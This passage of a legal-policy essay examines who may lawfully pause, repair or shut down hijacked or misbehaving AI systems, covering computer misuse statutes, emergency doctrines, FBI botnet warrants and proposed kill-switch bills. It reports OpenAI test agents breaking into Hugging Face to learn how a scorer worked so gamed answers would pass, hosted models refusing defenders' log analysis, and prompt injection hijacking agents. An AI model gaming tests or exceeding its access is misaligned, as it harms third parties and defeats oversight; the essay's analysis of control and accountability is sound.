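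| Delete or alter data there | Very high | Unauthorised damage on top of unauthorised access |

Forcing an update can carry a longer prison sentence than entering a system only to inspect it. It still ranks lower here because the owner once accepted the update channel, so the developer can at least argue that the owner consented.

Warning people is so safe that a rescuer has little excuse for delay. OpenAI took almost three months to report that an agent had broken into an Australian government website that holds Medicare statistics, and the government criticised the delay, according to Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*.

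### What the statutes prohibit

The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet. It is a separate offence to knowingly send a program, code or command and intentionally cause damage without authorisation. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

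Forcing a pause on the hospital's agent would make a program unavailable, which fits that definition even though the program was sending scam links. Removing the attacker's instructions from the agent's notes is a less clear case, because the developer could argue that this restores the integrity of the data. But the developer would first have to get into the agent's notes and read them, which the access offence would cover.

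The Supreme Court narrowed the access offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to obtain that information and his reason for wanting it didn't matter. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or can't enter a computer, or a given part of it. The Court left open whether a gate has to be technical or can also be a rule in a contract.

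The ruling could help a developer that already has a login. If the hospital lets the developer's support staff read the agent's logs to fix slow performance, reading the same logs to look for false links is probably not a federal crime. The ruling doesn't help a developer with no login. Because authorised access isn't a crime under the ruling even when the purpose is bad, a developer presumably can't rely on a good purpose to make unauthorised access legal.

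Britain's equivalent is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, which protects computer material against unauthorised access or modification. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer do anything with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The attempt needn't succeed or do any damage. The maximum sentence is two years.

Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data, or to hinder access to them, or who is reckless about those effects. Temporary impairment counts, so a two-hour pause could qualify. The maximum sentence is ten years.

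Under both sections, permission has to come from someone entitled to give it. Owning the software isn't enough. During a payment dispute, a freelance programmer used a hidden lock to disable a program he had written for a client, and magistrates convicted him under section 3 in *R v Whitaker* (1993). A developer that plans to disable customers' copies by letting their licences expire should therefore make sure the contract allows it.

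A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access without right that gets past a security measure, as well as interference with systems and data, at least in cases that aren't minor. The details differ between countries.

### Why a good motive rarely helps

To convict someone of unauthorised access under the British Act, prosecutors have to prove that the accused meant to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. They don't have to prove that the accused meant any harm. NCC Group, a security firm that campaigns to change the Act, describes it as banning unauthorised access "irrespective of intent or motive", which is right about motive but wrong about intent.

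In 2005, a judge convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a London security consultant, under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 for testing a website's security without permission. Cuthbert had donated money through the site for victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami, then began to suspect that it was fake. The site was genuine, and his test set off an alarm. The judge expressed regret at convicting him and fined him £400.

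One reason for such a strict rule is that a computer's owner can't easily tell an intruder who wants to help from a criminal, and criminals would all claim to be helping. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the British government fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. A well-meaning intruder may also delete evidence or switch off something that other systems need.

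The security industry replies that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules and report no trouble convicting criminals. That is a good argument for protecting people who look for flaws, but a weaker one for protecting people who repair someone else's computer uninvited, since those countries don't generally allow that either.

In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined to include the "correction" of a flaw. A developer that fixed a flaw in the hospital's agent might try to rely on this policy. But the policy doesn't stop state prosecutors from bringing charges or the hospital from suing, and the department can change it at any time.

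British researchers have even less to rely on. One told The Record that they had admitted to a senior police officer that they entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. A company can't get professional insurance on the basis of that kind of reassurance, or safely tell its staff to enter criminals' networks.

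### Four systems, four sets of options

With a hosted model, the safe actions are often enough. The developer can stop answering the agent's requests, which at worst breaches a contract. Undoing what the agent has already done is harder to justify. Suppose the agent has cancelled appointments in a hospital's calendar. The developer's engineers may be able to restore them using the agent's login. But the hospital provided that login so the agent could book patients, and never agreed to let another company's engineers edit the calendar, so they would be altering the hospital's data without permission.

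The hospital's own agent is a customer-run model, so the developer has fewer ways to stop it. It can withhold new versions, and it can let a licence lapse if the contract allows it. Otherwise it has to persuade somebody else to act. The cloud host can suspend the machines under its own contract with the hospital, and the company that carries the hospital's text messages may be able to block them. The developer may keep offering an update that the hospital has declined, but it may not bypass the refusal, which is what Delta accuses CrowdStrike of doing.

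The case for intervening without the owner's approval seems strongest when a stolen copy is on a thief's server. The thief has no right to the weights, and few people would mind if the developer deleted them. In a 2012 debate about the US statute, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, argued that the victim of a data theft keeps some authority over the stolen data and may be entitled to follow it onto the thief's machine. Orin Kerr, a law professor who specialises in computer crime, replied that authorisation has to come from the computer's owner, whoever owns the data.

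Kerr's reading fits the words of the statute better, and it is close to the definition in the British Act. It also protects bystanders, since thieves often store what they steal on computers they have hijacked. The developer can still cancel any accounts the thief used, go to the police and ask the host to take the copy down. In the United States it could send the host a copyright notice, although it isn't settled whether copyright covers weights.

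The developer of an open-weight model may be unable to cut off anyone's access and may have no contract to enforce. Everyone who downloaded the model has a lawful copy. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask the sites that distribute the faulty one to remove it or add a warning. Some model licences let the developer withdraw permission from people who break the licence terms, which gives the developer grounds to sue them but no right to enter their computers.

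### How Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents

When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped them without acting outside its own systems. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the main part of the attack began on 8 July and that the attack peaked on 11–13 July.

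OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, later concluded that the agents already knew how to produce answers and mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept those answers as honest. The 700 attackers were among about 1,200 agents that were exchanging messages.

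Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it used language models to sort security alerts, and several of the alerts were connected. It closed the hole, removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It hired outside investigators and reported the intrusion to the police. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

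During its own investigation, Hugging Face first tried to use commercial hosted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The models refused because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

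OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an internal alert flagged unusual activity at OpenAI. The company found evidence implicating its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day. OpenAI (2026) reports that it then deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, and restricted researchers' access to it. It also began notifying the owners of other services the agents had used.

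Each company acted only on its own machines and did not need to enter the other's. The basic legal distinction is between defending one's own system and entering someone else's. A victim may block, disconnect and rebuild anything it owns without proving who is attacking.

If Hugging Face had struck back, it might well have hit the wrong target. The agents had taken over four accounts on four other services, and according to OpenAI they used one to relay traffic and another to store data. Someone tracing the attack from Hugging Face could have first reached one of these accounts, whose owner had done nothing wrong. Behind it were the research computers of a company that was willing to help as soon as it knew what was happening. An attack on those computers could have destroyed the agent transcripts that METR and Redwood later studied.

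Defending only one's own system also leaves other systems exposed. Hugging Face could shut the agents out but couldn't keep them from going elsewhere. Only OpenAI could prevent that, and it has admitted missing signals that might have prompted an earlier response.

Nobody has shown that the intrusion was a crime by OpenAI. The US and British offences require a person to have intended to gain access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI did. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent. AI ethicists told the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* that the intrusion would have been a crime if a human had done it. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police report, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

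A rescuer who uses an agent shouldn't expect the same benefit of the doubt. If a developer tells an agent to break into a thief's server and delete the stolen weights, the developer has supplied the intent. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer quoted by Live Science, doubts that a company can avoid responsibility by saying its AI acted alone.

### Proposals to change the law

Hacking back means entering an attacker's computer to stop or investigate an attack. In the United States, Representative Tom Graves proposed allowing some of it in the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which he introduced in 2017 and again in 2019 but Congress never passed. The bill would have given victims of an intrusion a defence to criminal charges if they entered the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or destroy their own stolen files. They would have had to notify the FBI first,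 and anyone they harmed could still have sued them.

The bill might have let a developer delete its stolen weights from a thief's server. It would have done little for the hospital's patients, because the developer isn't the victim of that intrusion and the machine belongs to the hospital, not the attacker.

In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed a bill that would let the president license private operators to act against foreign cybercriminals, much as governments once licensed privateers through letters of marque. The bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In 2015 Congress passed a law on private cyber defence that let companies take defensive measures on their own systems, but required written consent for measures on other people's.

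British reform has been slow and narrower in scope. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities", Computer Weekly reported. The King's Speech of May 2026 put the reform in a National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. In early December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* still described the bill's effects in the future tense. The state-threats law that MI5 (2026) welcomed in July appears to be a separate measure.

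People briefed on the plan told The Record in May that the defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, without checking that it was real. They would also have to be British, do the work themselves and hold an accreditation that about 300 people, or 0.4% of the profession, have. The plan apparently didn't address scans by AI agents. Entering an attacker's server would stay illegal.

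Under those rules, an accredited engineer could find out from outside that the hospital's server was exposed, but would then have to stop without touching the agent. Portugal's 2025 law is more generous to researchers, but it too protects only those who look for flaws and report them at once, and it forbids them to install malware or do other harm, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026).

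The CyberUp Campaign, an industry group, wants British courts to weigh the benefit of an act against its harm and to ask whether the person kept the risks low, acted in good faith and was competent. Briefly pausing the hospital's texts might pass that test. Installing a new model overnight probably wouldn't, because the developer can't know what else it might break.

### Could an emergency excuse the intrusion?

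Older legal doctrines sometimes excuse people who interfere with someone else's property to prevent harm. A rescuer charged with computer misuse might raise four of them as defenses.

**Necessity.** A person may sometimes break the law to prevent a greater evil. In England, the related defence of duress of circumstances requires a threat of death or serious injury. US courts that allow a necessity defence generally ask whether the harm was imminent, whether the accused chose the lesser evil and whether they had a legal alternative. In 2001 the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts can recognise the defence when a statute doesn't provide for it.

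Patients losing money to a scam wouldn't meet the English test. The developer would have a better case if the agent were cancelling urgent cancer treatment, but a prosecutor would still ask why the developer hadn't called the cloud host, the text-message company or the police. Germany's necessity rule also covers danger to property, but the developer must still have had no other way to avert the danger.

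**Implied consent.** Doctors may treat an unconscious patient who urgently needs help. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, extends this to other emergencies. A person may act without someone's consent to prevent harm to them if there is no time to ask and no reason to believe they would refuse.

This argument fits the hospital case well if nobody answers the phone and the hospital has never objected to a pause, since most hospitals would want the texts stopped. It fails if the hospital has opted out or if someone with authority there refuses. Another limit is that the rule concerns civil liability. Under the British Act, the question is whether the rescuer had consent, and believing that the hospital would have agreed is different from believing that it had agreed.

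British judges accept implied consent for ordinary uses of a computer. In 2006 the High Court heard the case of a teenager who had sent his former employer about five million emails. The court reasoned that someone who runs an email server consents to receiving email, but not to a flood intended to disrupt the server. Similarly, a hospital that connects an agent to the internet presumably expects people to send it messages, but not to reprogram it.

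**Managing another's affairs.** If a pipe bursts while the neighbours are on holiday, German and French law let someone fix it and claim the cost. The doctrine comes from the Roman law of *negotiorum gestio*. In Germany the helper must act in the owner's interest and in line with their actual or presumed wishes. The helper must also tell the owner as soon as possible and wait for their decision, unless delay would be dangerous. A helper averting imminent danger is liable only for intentional harm or gross negligence.

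A developer that paused a German hospital's texts and left a message for the duty manager would come close to meeting those conditions. French law doesn't allow such help against the owner's opposition. German law overrides the owner's wishes only in limited cases, such as when the helper performs a duty of the owner's that must be performed in time to serve the public interest. Protecting patients from fraud committed through the hospital's own system might count, but that argument would be new. The doctrine mainly settles costs between the helper and the owner, and doesn't clearly excuse a crime. English law has no general version of it.

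Under maritime salvage law, someone who saves a ship or cargo in danger at sea can claim a reward even without a contract. The 1989 International Convention on Salvage usually allows payment only if the rescue succeeds, and the reward can't exceed the value of what was saved. A rescuer who acts despite the owner's "express and reasonable prohibition" gets nothing.

The word "reasonable" makes salvage more useful than the other doctrines when an owner refuses help. If the hospital refuses because its own staff are already stopping the texts, the refusal is reasonable and the developer should stay out. If a manager refuses because the developer's warning is embarrassing, while patients keep losing money, a developer who intervenes anyway could still deserve payment under a similar rule.

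But salvage law covers property in danger in water, and a judge is unlikely to extend it to a booking agent. It also determines who gets paid, not whether someone may enter a computer. The ordinary reward depends on the value of the property saved, whereas stopping the texts mainly protects the patients' money. The convention does provide a separate payment for salvors who try to prevent environmental damage, so lawmakers have dealt with a similar gap before.

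### Programs that repair other people's computers

Some people have illegally released worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, to repair machines without their owners' approval. In August 2003, while a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows, someone released Welchia, a worm that got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's fix and restarted the machine. Its constant search for new computers overloaded networks. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada, and in September the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants was down for several hours after an infection.

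Later worms targeted cameras, routers and other cheap devices that owners rarely update. Hajime, which appeared in 2016, blocked some of the routes that criminal worms used and left a message in which its anonymous author claimed to be "just a white hat". The author could have sent the worm new instructions at any time, so the devices' owners were depending on that person's good intentions.

In *AntibIoTic* (2017), De Donno, Dragoni and colleagues compared Hajime with two similar programs, Linux.Wifatch and BrickerBot. Hajime and Linux.Wifatch tried to notify owners, but their protection disappeared when the device restarted. BrickerBot looked for a lasting fix and, if it couldn't find one, overwrote the device's storage, often leaving the device useless. The researchers condemned this and proposed a gentler worm that would clean a device, warn the owner and make permanent changes only if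 the owner did nothing. They conceded that breaking in without consent would still be illegal in several countries.

Bonacina, Echegoyen and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in rotten apples*, simulated what happens when such a "white worm" waits for the owner. Their worm lies dormant on a device and asks the owner to install an update. If the owner hasn't done so after a while, the worm becomes active, spreads to other devices and forces the update. Let γ be the rate at which owners respond and ε the rate at which dormant worms become active. The chance that a worm becomes active before the owner responds is then:

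ε / (ε + γ)

If owners take a day on average to update a device and the worm waits a week on average before activating, only one worm in eight becomes active. The update removes the others before they can spread to neighbours whose owners would have ignored the warning. If the worm waits only an hour on average, 96% become active, but most owners have had no real chance to decide.

In the simulations, a white worm that gave owners time to act worked when every device could reach every other. On a random network, it failed to spread unless it acted quickly relative to owners. On a network where some devices had many more connections than others, over 20% of devices stayed infected with the malicious worm however fast the white worm acted. When owners were slow to respond, the malicious worm could take over nearly the whole network before the white worm caught up. Bonacina and colleagues conclude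 that a white worm has to act too fast to leave the decision to owners for long.

Their model also favours the white worm by assuming that every forced update works and breaks nothing. Welchia's author seems to have assumed much the same.

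## Using a court warrant or a government order

A public authority can sometimes get the legal permission that a private rescuer lacks. In the United States, one judge can let the FBI change thousands of privately owned devices without asking their owners. Australia's government can send its own specialists into a hospital's network. Most other laws and proposals only let an authority order a company to act, which helps only if that company can access the system.

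### How one warrant can cover thousands of machines

Federal judges in the US issue search warrants under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Investigators have to show probable cause, roughly a good reason to think they will find evidence of a crime or things used to commit it. Until late 2016 a magistrate judge, who handles warrants and other early steps in federal cases, could usually authorise a search only within one of the country's 94 judicial districts. Cleaning up a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, could therefore have required dozens of warrants.

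On 28 April 2016 the Supreme Court sent Congress an amendment that relaxed this limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures*, and Congress let it take effect that December. The amendment, which U.S. Courts (2015) published in draft, lets one judge authorise remote searches outside the district in two situations. The first is when somebody has used technical means to hide a computer's location. The second, which suits botnets, is when investigators are looking into the federal offence of damaging computers without authorisation and the damaged computers are in at least five districts.

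The federal rule on search warrants lets investigators search computers and seize or copy information, but it doesn't mention repairs. The Justice Department argues that an intruder's program is property used in a crime, which a warrant may cover, so the FBI can copy the program as evidence and then delete it from the owner's machine. This argument is harder to make when the FBI changes a setting or blocks a connection, because it isn't taking anything. Courts have had few chances to consider the point, since owners usually learn of a warrant only after the FBI has used it.

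### Operation Masquerade

The Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade on 7 April 2026. Since at least 2024, a unit of Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, had been breaking into thousands of TP-Link routers in homes and small offices worldwide. When someone types a web address, the router queries a Domain Name System (DNS) server to find which computer to contact. The GRU changed the routers' settings to send these queries to its own servers. For selected victims, the servers directed traffic to imitations of real services such as Microsoft's webmail, which let the GRU collect passwords and emails.

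The operation had six main steps:

1. The FBI wrote a series of commands for the hijacked routers.
2. The government tested them on the affected hardware and firmware, with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the US military.
3. A federal court in Philadelphia authorised the FBI to send them to compromised routers in the United States. The victims were in more than 23 states.
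4. The commands collected evidence of what the GRU had done on each router.
5. They removed the GRU's servers from the DNS settings, so that the router got legitimate ones from its internet provider, and closed the route by which the GRU had got in.
6. The FBI worked with internet providers to tell the routers' users.

According to the department, the commands didn't collect the content of communications or interfere with the routers' normal operation. An owner could undo the changes at any time by pressing the reset button or changing the settings on the router's web page. These assurances come from the government's own tests, but they are specific enough that an owner or security researcher could check some of them.

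The FBI had used similar warrants at least three times before. The table compares the four operations.

| Operation | Machines | What the FBI did | What the owner still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, 2021 | Hundreds of email servers running Microsoft Exchange | Copied and deleted web shells, small programs that gave intruders remote control | Install Microsoft's fix and look for other malware |
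| KV Botnet, announced in January 2024 | Hundreds of routers, mostly old Cisco and NetGear models | Deleted the malware and blocked contact with the devices that controlled it | Replace the router, because restarting it removed the protection |
| PlugX, announced in January 2025 | More than 4,000 computers in the US | Sent a command that made the malware delete itself | Look for anything else the intruders had left |
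| Masquerade, 2026 | TP-Link routers | Reset the DNS settings and closed the GRU's way in | Update the firmware or replace the router |

In 2021 the FBI removed only the intruders' programs and left the underlying flaw open, but by 2026 it was also changing the owners' settings. The protection in the KV Botnet case was deliberately temporary. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* warns that restarting a router without taking further steps would make it vulnerable to reinfection.

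### What would carry over to AI systems

Suppose the same hidden instruction has hijacked booking agents at hospitals in six states, and the agents are texting false payment links. The attacker has probably committed the damage offence, because the instruction changed the agents' notes and cancelled appointments. One judge could then authorise the FBI to copy and delete the lines the attacker added to each agent's notes. If the hospitals were all in one district, an ordinary warrant from a local judge would be enough.

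The developer could make this much faster by preparing and testing a narrow command in advance. Private companies already help in this way, and Microsoft contributed technical work to Operation Masquerade. The developer could also give the FBI the logs it needs for its warrant application. A judge can approve a warrant by telephone, so the paperwork needn't take weeks.

Without such preparation, these operations are too slow to help a hospital whose agent is defrauding patients. American agencies and their allies publicly warned about the hackers behind the KV Botnet in May 2023, but the FBI didn't clean the infected routers until December.

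Testing would also be harder. Two routers of the same model with the same firmware behave almost identically, but two copies of the same AI model may have different instructions, tools and notes. A command that safely removes one line at one hospital could therefore stop another hospital's agent from finding its waiting list.

Privacy would also be a bigger problem. The FBI could reset the DNS server address on a router without learning much about its owner, but finding the attacker's lines in an agent's notes requires searching text that may mention patients and their illnesses. A judge could require the FBI to use software that picks out only the lines matching a known attack, but it might miss a reworded version. Because an AI agent has no reset button, the FBI would have to save the notes before changing anything, and the weights too if it meant to replace them, so that the hospital could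 undo the changes.

Investigators also need a suspected crime to get a warrant, and American computer offences depend on what a person intended or knew. If an AI agent deletes a database without anyone directing it to, they may have no offence to name in their application. Warrants are therefore better suited to hijacked systems than to the control incidents that concern NIST and its partner agencies.

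If the FBI has no technical way into the system, it may ask a court to make the developer help, but it's unclear how far a court could go. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple objected, and the FBI got into the phone another way before a higher court could rule. A judge in New York refused a similar request that year. An order to send a pause command through an existing channel would require less of the developer than an order to write new software, so it would probably have a better chance in court.

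### Objections about notice and privacy

The owners in these operations are victims rather than suspects, but they can't object before government code runs on their machines. Rule 41 requires officers to make reasonable efforts to give them a copy of the warrant, but the FBI often doesn't know who they are. It then relies on internet providers to pass on a message, which a cautious customer might mistake for a scam. If a hospital rents its machines, the cloud company can tell the hospital, but patients whose details are in the agent's notes may never hear about the search.

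In its comments on the 2016 amendment, the civil liberties group ACLU cited a much narrower alternative by the law professor Orin Kerr. It would have allowed these remote searches only when investigators couldn't reasonably find out where a computer was. Home routers can usually be traced through their internet providers, so under Kerr's rule the FBI would probably have needed a warrant in each district.

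The government has acted with more consent from owners in the past. In 2011 a court let it take over the servers controlling a botnet called Coreflood and send infected computers a command to stop the malware. The malware started again whenever a computer restarted, so the government kept resending the command. Before removing the malware permanently, the FBI asked owners for written permission.

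That seems a good model for AI systems. A pause under a warrant could come first, because it protects the patients and involves reading little or no data. The hospital could then decide whether to let anyone edit the agent's notes. Asking every owner beforehand would be fairer still, but it takes time and might warn the attacker.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American statute yet gives the government a power designed to stop AI systems. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a system. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would get no direct access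 to the company's servers.

The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system or a product containing one, offers the technology to others through a hosted or similar service, and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Falling cloud prices could take some models below the threshold, but the Secretary would have to update the definitions every year.

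Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to:

- stop the model from producing output;
- cut off its users;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

When writing those rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated set of measures much like the list by O'Brien and colleagues, from slowing a model down to moving its customers to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

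The emergency power depends on a "covered incident". Such an incident could be sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. It could also be unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The last category is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Companies would have to report each incident within 15 days of learning of it.

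Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident has occurred, not just that there is a serious risk of one. This power is narrower than the sponsors' summary suggests. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The difference may be small in practice, because three of the four kinds of incident don't require any harm.

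The order must be proportionate. A company that receives one must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the automatic records of what it did). Wiping a dangerous model would also destroy much of the evidence about what went wrong. The company must also tell operators and users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. The department must verify compliance, by audit or inspection if necessary.

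A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while the company waits. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it. The bill gives customers no such right, so a hospital that lost its booking agent would have to persuade the developer to appeal.

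A company could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day for breaking the law's ordinary requirements and up to $20 million a day for breaking its emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year from its model could owe that much after defying an order for 25 days.

The bill gives companies no immunity from their customers' claims. If the developer obeyed an order and the hospital sued over the lost service, the developer could cite the order or its contract in its defense.

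### Hijacked models, tests and customers' copies

The bill seems to cover a model that an outsider has hijacked. A booking agent that pursues the scammer's goal fits the definition of loss of control, because neither the developer nor the hospital intended that goal. The agencies' term "control incident" excludes agents acting on an adversary's instructions, but the bill has no such exception. A company might reply that an agent obeying hidden text hasn't escaped anyone's control, since it is following its input. Because the bill's wording is broad, developers might have to report every successful prompt injection, however trivial, and CISA could have trouble finding the serious cases.

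It's less clear that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, although the sponsors cite the break-in as a reason for the bill. Incidents count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was running a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents on the open internet are no longer in one. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the phrase covers the whole episode. The bill also covers only technology that a company offers to others, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, and OpenAI hadn't released the model. Lieu and Moran could amend the bill so that the testing exception ends as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

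The most serious uncertainty is whether the duty covers copies that customers run themselves. A developer must be able to "shut down such technology", which could include every copy it has supplied. On that reading, the developer would have to build a remote stop into the hospital's copy. Anthropic would also need one in the Pentagon's copies of Claude, which is what the Department of War feared. On a narrower reading, the duty covers only the services that the developer runs itself. The Secretary could then order neither the developer nor the hospital to stop the hospital's agent, because the developer couldn't reach it and the hospital doesn't earn $500 million from the model.

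Open-weight models raise the same difficulty. A developer that only publishes weights and earns little from them falls outside the bill, while a large cloud company that sells access to the model might fall within it. When updating the definitions, the Secretary has to consider how companies make weights available, so the first set of rules might settle some of these questions.

Those rules may never exist, because the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November and lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu wants the House to pass it before then. If it doesn't, somebody will have to reintroduce the bill, but Lieu will be in a better position to get it a vote because House Democrats, who take control in January, have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

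### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic wants the government to have a power of this kind, but with a much higher threshold. The company's June 2026 statement, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for legal authority to block dangerous deployments. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the bill's terms.

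The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would report such risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department or official could suspend one.

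H.R. 9917 lets the government act after an incident without first going to court, though a court may review the order later. Anthropic's draft lets the government act before anyone is hurt, but only with a judge's approval. That requirement would have made it harder for the government to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours, as it did in June. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this safeguard, but it is still reasonable, since a judge could have asked the government to explain the threat before millions of customers lost access. However, a judge who hears only emergency cases about biological weapons may defer heavily to the government's experts.

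The hospital could not rely on either the $1 billion figure or the 50-casualty figure, because its patients are losing perhaps a few hundred dollars each. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. The FRONTIER Act would also let the government halt dangerous deployments, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, and would require developers to publish safety information, report incidents and submit to outside review.

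### The EU AI Act

The European Union already has a law, the AI Act, that can force a company to correct or withdraw an AI system. Most of its relevant duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that sort emergency patients, screen job applicants or control parts of the electricity supply. Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts such a system on the market under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. The provider may be a software firm that built its product around another developer's model.

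The stop-button requirement that Perez describes is in Article 14. Under Article 26, if deployers have reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform deployers. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must investigate the cause and tell the authorities. The article does not give the provider access to anyone's computers, so a careful provider would still include the customer's consent to disabling their copy in its contract.

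Under Articles 79 to 83 of the EU AI Act, a national authority that suspects a system poses a risk evaluates it. If the authority finds a breach, it can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. It must then inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or 30 days if the Act prohibits the practice outright. Article 82 also lets the authority demand action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Companies normally have a right to be heard first, except in urgent cases, and can challenge an order in the national courts.

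Under the original Act, the duties in Articles 14, 20 and 26 were to start on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The authorities' powers have applied since August 2026, but authorities can't find that a provider has broken these duties until the duties start.

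The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic supply for many uses. Since August 2026 it has been able to require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Withdrawing a model stops new supplies, but it doesn't necessarily stop customers from running copies they already have.

An agent that only books appointments is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, though one that decided which patients needed emergency care first would be. So a European hospital couldn't rely on the Act to get its hijacked booking agent stopped, whether before or after December 2027, and its own right to turn the agent off would be more useful.

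### Emergency powers in Britain and Australia

British MPs from several parties have proposed letting a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. Their amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, published as UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would require the minister to have reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure with catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The power would apply whether or not the AI had acted autonomously, so it would cover a hijacked system.

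The amendment would require data centres to install equipment for a shutdown, set up secure lines to the government and hold regular exercises. If a company broke these rules, officials could turn off its systems themselves. The company could then go to the High Court, which could cancel the measure or order compensation. The minister would have to explain any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days.

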